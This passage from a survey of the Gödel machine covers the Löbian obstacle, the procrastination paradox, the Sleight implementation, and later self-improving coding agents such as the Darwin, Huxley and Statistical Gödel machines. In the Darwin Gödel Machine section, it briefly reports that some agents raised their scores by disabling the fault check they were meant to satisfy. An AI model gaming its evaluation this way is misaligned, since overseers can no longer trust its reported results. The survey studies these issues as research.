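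The value of continuing unchanged is also hard to bound from above. The machine cannot prove its axioms consistent, so it cannot rule out that its current searcher will find a contradiction. From a contradiction, the searcher could "prove" that any program is useful, and it might happen to choose the best one. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing.

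Some target theorems avoid these difficulties. In the lever example, no later program can earn more than the maximum reward, however the machine comes to adopt it, and waiting only loses reward. But Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the searcher is harder to prove useful than it seems, because finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are good. The proof would be easier if the saved time went to the solver and the searcher still found the same rewrites at the same times, because it would not have to show whether those rewrites were useful.

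Schmidhuber did answer the related question of what prevents later self-changes from being destructive. He argued that any proof of a target theorem also shows that the change is good for all the later changes it affects, so a single proof covers every level of learning to learn. If the axioms are sound, this guarantees a higher expected total, because utility covers the rest of the machine's life. It doesn't guarantee that each later change will be good, since gains from some could outweigh losses from others. The argument also doesn't overcome the Löbian obstacle, which concerns whether the machine can find such a proof in the first place. Because the target theorem covers all later changes, its proof has to account for the decisions of a searcher whose reliability the machine cannot fully prove.

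### The procrastination paradox

Adding an axiom that the system's proofs are true would make it inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give an informal example of how too much trust can go wrong. An agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything as it is. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. The agent reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

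Without the extra axiom, an agent using standard set theory cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the way standard set theory avoids the procrastination paradox.

The paradox matters for a relaxed version of the target theorem that Schmidhuber also allows, in which ≥ replaces >. The machine may then make any rewrite it can prove is no worse than continuing, and the optimality theorem guarantees only that the rewrite is at least as good as waiting for another. Putting off the button press meets this condition, since the agent's argument shows that waiting is no worse than pressing. Delaying would not meet the original condition, because nothing is strictly better than a certain press.

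The relaxed condition causes the paradox only if the agent also trusts its future proofs, which a Gödel machine with sound axioms cannot do in general. A known final step would also help avoid the paradox, because an agent with sound axioms would have no later version to rely on at that step and would press the button. The danger arises if designers combine the relaxed condition with an unsafe way around the Löbian obstacle and set no deadline. Relaxing the condition doesn't remove the obstacle either. If the present searcher happened to find a contradiction and adopt the best possible program, most rewrites would still be worse than continuing.

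### Proposed ways round the obstacle

One approach gives successive versions of the machine different axiom systems. Starting from standard set theory, T₀, one can build stronger systems T₁, T₂ and so on, each with an added axiom that everything the previous system proves is true. A machine using T₇ can then trust a successor that uses T₆. But each rewrite moves down one level, so this machine can justify only seven rewrites this way. Fallenstein and Soares don't consider this solution satisfactory.

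Fallenstein and Soares find more promise in an infinite sequence of sound formal systems, each of which can prove that the next is right about a limited class of statements. These statements say that a condition holds at every time n, where a computer can check the condition for any given n. One example is that the machine will not destroy the world up to time n. An agent using this sequence can justify an unlimited number of rewrites if its utilities are computable and later rewards count for progressively less, but it cannot rely on the next system's proofs of more complex statements. Fallenstein and Soares could not readily transfer their methods to Gödel machines, for which the value of continuing unchanged remains a problem.

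Another option is to let the machine treat a proof that a statement is provable like a proof of the statement itself. This would be enough for the machine that asks an assistant for help. But Weaver shows that it fails in other cases, such as when the machine proves that "either A is true or A is provable" but can't prove either part. He proposes a new predicate, "assertible", for statements that one has a perfect justification for asserting. His system proves that all its theorems and its own consistency are assertible. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that one is assertible. However, it can't in general infer A from "A is assertible", and it doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. The machine's designers would therefore have to let it act on statements that it has proved assertible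 but hasn't proved outright.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically help either. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which does this to avoid the obstacle, is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Limits on time and memory are not enough by themselves either. A machine with a finite life could in principle check every proof that its successor might find, but it would have to do all of the successor's work in advance. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so a similar obstacle can arise even when all proofs are bounded in length.

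Zhang and colleagues propose giving up exact trust. Their introspective program simulates its own code for at most T steps, evaluates the result and then modifies itself. It requires only approximate trust in its successor over the same T steps. Because the evaluation is bounded, it always finishes, but it misses any harm or benefit that appears later. They accept that such a program is not globally optimal and can only approach optimality as T grows without limit. In their appendix, they transfer Schmidhuber's optimality theorem to another version, which must prove target theorems before changing itself. This version makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, so it also faces the Löbian obstacle.

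## From proof to testing: attempts to build one and its place in the debate, 2011 to 2026

### Sleight and the unfinished implementation

Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA tried to build a Gödel machine that kept the proof requirement. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber presented early work in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), and in 2013 Steunebrink described his progress to Muehlhauser.

He had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can read and change itself. A compiler translates programs from the language Scheme into Sleight's own code, which runs on a virtual machine (a program that imitates a simple computer). A running program can read and change the machine's registers, including the list of function calls in progress and the value of every variable. Because Sleight stores all code in variables, the program can also rewrite its own source code.

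Older self-inspecting languages treated each interpreter as a program run by another interpreter, and so on without end. Steunebrink objected that the rules of such a machine would never reach a foundation. Sleight has one interpreter and a stack of its saved states, which gives the same access without infinite nesting.

Steunebrink also wanted the machine to choose when to inspect itself. A machine that could adjust its registers only at 2 a.m. each night, for example, would have full access to itself but little control over timing. He therefore divided Sleight's operation into very small blocks and allowed an interruption between any two of them. This gave an average desktop computer about 50 million chances a second to start an inspection, and he considered this part of the problem solved.

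The proofs were still missing in 2013, when Steunebrink was working on encoding Sleight's operational semantics, the exact rules for what each instruction does, inside a program that Sleight could run. A proof searcher would need these rules as its hardware axioms. It would also have to reason about code that was running, had limited resources and contained the theorem prover itself, whereas researchers in automated reasoning usually assume that the subject does not change. Steunebrink said that Löb's theorem might be another difficulty. He was consulting on the project with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that was studying the Löbian obstacle.

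He also doubted the larger plan of programming an "ultimate algorithm", starting it and waiting. He thought a growing AI system might need long interaction with people, occasional tests like those children take at school, and corrections. He said he was hedging his bets by also working on AERA, an architecture meant to grow from a small initial program. Nobody has since completed a full Gödel machine.

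### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The systems that revived the name in 2025 dropped the proof requirement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that, without restrictive assumptions, proving that a change to an AI system will be beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool might seem certain to help a programming agent, but a tool designed for a different setup could confuse the agent. Their system instead makes the change and measures the result.

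It works on coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, often called a scaffold, that gives the model tools and organizes its work. The agents rewrite only the scaffold, and the language model stays fixed. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
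2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which creates a child.
3. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

A Gödel machine could accept a temporary loss if it had proved that a larger gain would follow. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot establish this in advance, so it partly compensates by keeping weaker agents in an archive, in case their descendants perform better. The ancestry of its best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, includes two agents that scored lower than their parents.

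The success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% after 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements resembled ordinary software engineering. Agents learned to view files by line, make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best attempt.

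The final score was 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Choosing the top scorer on a small set of tasks partly rewards luck and a good fit to those tasks. The SWE-bench scores may also be somewhat too high, because they come from a subset that the search used.

Two comparison runs tested the main parts of the method. In the first, the original agent wrote every modification, so improved agents never modified others. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. Both runs finished with lower scores than the full system on both benchmarks. The first run matters more for recursive self-improvement because it suggests that better agents also made better modifications.

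Some of the gains carried over to other settings. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent 59.5%. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, but the best Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%.

The agents cannot change the archive, the selection of parents or the tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that, in an experiment on reducing a known fault, some agents raised their score by disabling the check for that fault.

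### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, question this assumption. Schmidhuber is one of the authors, and the name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, as the expected score of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends:

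CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], where a′ ranges over a and all its eventual descendants

Here U is the average success rate on the benchmark. This value is not known during the search, so the machine estimates it by pooling the tests taken so far by all agents in the clade and calculating the share passed. Suppose agent A passed 36 of 60 tests and its descendants passed 50 of 140, while agent B passed 27 of 60 and its descendants passed 83 of 140. A's own score is higher, 60% against 45%, but B's clade has passed 55% of its tests and A's only 43%. The machine would therefore be more likely to choose B as the next parent. It draws a random value around each estimate and picks the agent with the highest value, so an agent with few tests still has a chance of being chosen.

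Wang and colleagues prove that a machine that knew the true CMP could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine, under four assumptions:

- Only the score of the final agent matters, and the machine earns nothing along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so the expected result doesn't depend on when a test takes place or what happened before.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Every self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

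These assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard, including the single life and the resources spent searching for proofs. The theorem also applies to the true CMP, which depends on the best agent still to come, whereas the estimate averages the results of descendants already produced. The theorem therefore gives a reason to judge an agent by its descendants, but the optimality guarantee doesn't extend to the program that Wang and colleagues ran.

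Their experiments support the criticism of ordinary scores. In the version Wang and colleagues published in 2026, the scores used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and by SICA, a similar self-improving coding agent, correlated only weakly with the performance of an agent's best descendant (0.27 to 0.44). The clade estimate, calculated without the branch containing that descendant, correlated more strongly (0.51 to 0.87).

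The gain in final performance was less clear. Starting from 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% (34 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% (32) and SICA 50.0% (30). The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it ran tests and modifications in parallel. In a larger run, its best agent solved 40.1% of the tasks from a related benchmark that it had never seen, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent using the same language model.

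### A limit on the chance of error

A benchmark gain may be due to chance, and the more changes a system accepts, the greater the risk that at least one of them doesn't help. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a limit on the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. The designer chooses the limit δ, for example 5%.

The system may look for promising changes in any way it likes. Before adopting one, it freezes the candidate and sets an error level αₖ for this kth attempt. It then compares the candidate with the current version on fresh data. The test must have a probability of at most αₖ of accepting a candidate that is no better. One suitable choice is

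αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 5%, the levels are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, which add up to 5% over an unlimited number of attempts. The probability of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it never exceeds δ. The attempts need not be independent, but each test must be valid given everything that happened before it.

In one demonstration, the system trained an image classifier and proposed continuing the training at a lower learning rate. In 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, the new version was right where the old one was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the system adopted the change. The next candidate had scored 0.43 percentage points higher during development. On fresh draws, it was right where the current version was wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so the system kept the current version.

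Small improvements take many comparisons to confirm. For one simple test that Wu and colleagues analyze, a true gain of 10 percentage points needs about 2,400 comparisons to have a 90% chance of acceptance at the 2.5% error level, and a gain of 1 point needs about 236,000. Later attempts need more because their error levels are lower. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from any one test also has a fixed limit, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes.

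The statistical method's benefit over simpler methods is uncertain. In 2,000 simulated runs on a numerical problem, accepting changes after a quick screening produced at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs, while the statistical method produced none. But an ordinary 5% test at every step also produced none and used fewer resources. In the September 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues reclassified several of their earlier learning results as exploratory because the data didn't establish that the accepted changes had passed valid tests.

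Their guarantee covers a chosen score, whereas Schmidhuber's target theorem compares the machine's whole future with and without the rewrite. The guarantee also requires the evaluator, the test data and the record of error levels already used to stay outside the system's control. This brings back the kind of fixed part that Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to remove.

### Later systems of 2026

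*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how an agent decides what to modify. Earlier systems usually showed the agent a single failed attempt. This one can also show it attempts at two different tasks, which may reveal a recurring weakness, or another agent's attempt at the same task. With a fixed open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a system that scores agents by their descendants' performance, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, and uses a frozen evaluator.

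*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) made a stricter comparison and found smaller gains. It gave several methods the same number of evaluations and tested the resulting agents on tasks that the search had not used. Across two language models and two benchmarks, agents selected by the Huxley-Gödel method scored 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the starting agent. Taking the best of 96 early modifications gained about half as much, 1.6 to 3.2 points. The starting scaffold was only a prompt and a loop that allowed one retry, so the results may not carry over to larger systems.

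### How tests can mislead a self-improving system

Even a test without random errors can lead a system in the wrong direction. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every update raises the test score and lowers the true score. The test has a time limit, and the true score counts every task that the program eventually solves. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Test score | True score |
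|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the program fast enough at one task for it to count toward the score, but the program can no longer solve another task that it used to solve slowly. The test measures the score perfectly, and no deception is involved. A statistical guarantee wouldn't help, because every update does improve the measured score. The construction doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but coding benchmarks commonly have time limits, and the Darwin Gödel Machine puts a strict limit on every run. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost abilities.

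A Gödel machine whose utility function was the true score would reject all three updates. If its designer had used the timed score instead, the machine could prove each update useful and accept it. Proof removes errors in measuring the chosen goal, but the designer still has to choose the right goal.

Randomness doesn't remove the limits on automated gates either. Moser and colleagues show that a randomized gate that always halts and has at most a one-in-three chance of error on each proposal could be turned into a perfect gate, which they had already proved impossible. Wu and colleagues' statistical method doesn't contradict this because it limits only false acceptances and may miss any number of real improvements.

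### Whether AI-written proofs revive the original design

By late 2026, AI systems were solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, in some cases with proofs that a computer had checked line by line. This weakens one of the main reasons for giving up on the Gödel machine. Unlike Schmidhuber's initial searcher, a language model can suggest a long argument without first trying vast numbers of shorter programs. The model wouldn't have to be reliable, because the machine would still check that every step followed from the axioms.

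AI provers could help directly with some rewrites. For example, a prover might well find a proof that a new sorting routine always gives the same output as the old one in fewer steps, since both facts follow from the code and the hardware rules. The Gödel machine would still have to prove that installing the routine now is better than continuing its search.

Most changes that improve today's agents are of a different kind. One such change lets an agent make several attempts and choose the best one. The axioms can describe the language model exactly, since its weights are a finite list of numbers. But the value of the change depends on which tasks people will give the agent and how their software will respond. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber says the axioms formalize the "known probabilistic properties" of the environment. For a programming agent in ordinary use, nobody knows these properties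 well enough to write them down. If the axioms are too weak, the target theorem may have no proof, however good the prover is. Axioms that are strong but wrong can allow a proof that passes a computer's check of every line, even though its conclusion is false in the real world.

Wu and colleagues say that the model of the system and the proof are both hard to obtain in practice. AI provers have made progress on finding proofs. Tests don't need a full model because they sample the world directly, so they remain useful even when proofs are easy to obtain.

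A language model inside the proof searcher might also make some target theorems harder to prove. The machine has to bound what it would gain by continuing to search, which is probably harder when the searcher is a large neural network than when it follows a simple fixed schedule. The Löbian obstacle would still limit what the axioms can prove, however good the prover is.

### What the design is cited for

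Writers on recursive self-improvement often present the Gödel machine as a formal version of Good's argument that machines could design better machines. The newsletter Turing Post says Schmidhuber gave recursive self-improvement "a formal expression". The description fits the mechanism, but Schmidhuber's theorem gives no rate of improvement, so it is no evidence for the intelligence explosion Good predicted.

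The design has been more useful as a model for studying self-modification. It specifies what the system may change and what it must prove first, so researchers can ask whether a program could trust its successor or keep its goals. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes both the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine with one formal model, in which the program and the machinery that improves it are parts of a single changing state. If every step is computable from a fixed source of outside information, an ordinary program with access to that source can simulate the whole process. Self-modification may make a system much faster or better at its tasks, but it cannot by itself make an uncomputable problem computable.

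Builders of practical systems treat the Gödel machine mainly as an ideal to approximate. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) groups the Darwin and Huxley machines with SICA and an earlier system called Gödel Agent under the heading "Gödel-style" self-improvement. In all four systems, an agent works on its own code. But the way the Darwin and Huxley machines accept changes is closer to Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s than to the Gödel machine. That algorithm also judged modifications by their measured results and kept the rule for judging them fixed.

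In a September 2026 note, written when startups were describing themselves as recursive self-improvement companies, Schmidhuber cites the machine as part of his claim to priority. He lists it as the mathematically optimal form of recursive self-improvement, in a line of work going back to 1987. He argues that cheaper computing has made self-improving software practical, but that full recursive self-improvement will also require self-improving hardware in the physical world.

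He told the news magazine *Der Spiegel* that he expects the real leap to come when robots can operate the machines and tools that only humans can operate now (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). Robots could then build more robots and improve them, which he called the ultimate form of scaling. Factories and robots would make a Gödel machine's axioms even harder to write, since the axioms would have to cover materials, breakdowns and people's actions.

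Others quoted in the article saw a different main difficulty. Jeff Clune, a co-author of the Darwin Gödel Machine and co-founder of the startup Recursive Superintelligence, thought solutions to the known obstacles existed but needed refining. He gave self-improving AI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and 50% within five. Zitong Yang, who had just completed a doctorate on the subject at Stanford, considered verification the real gap. He pointed out that people still chose which part of the code an AI should improve and had to check the results.

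In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) questioned the idea that intelligence depends on self-reference. He observed that AI systems now outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, although nobody had to build self-reference into them. They can discuss themselves because they learned to discuss almost everything. The Gödel machine does not depend on the idea he questioned, since its initial solver can be any ordinary program. But his observation fits the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose language model needed no special ability to modify itself. It could already edit code, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave it its own scaffold to edit.
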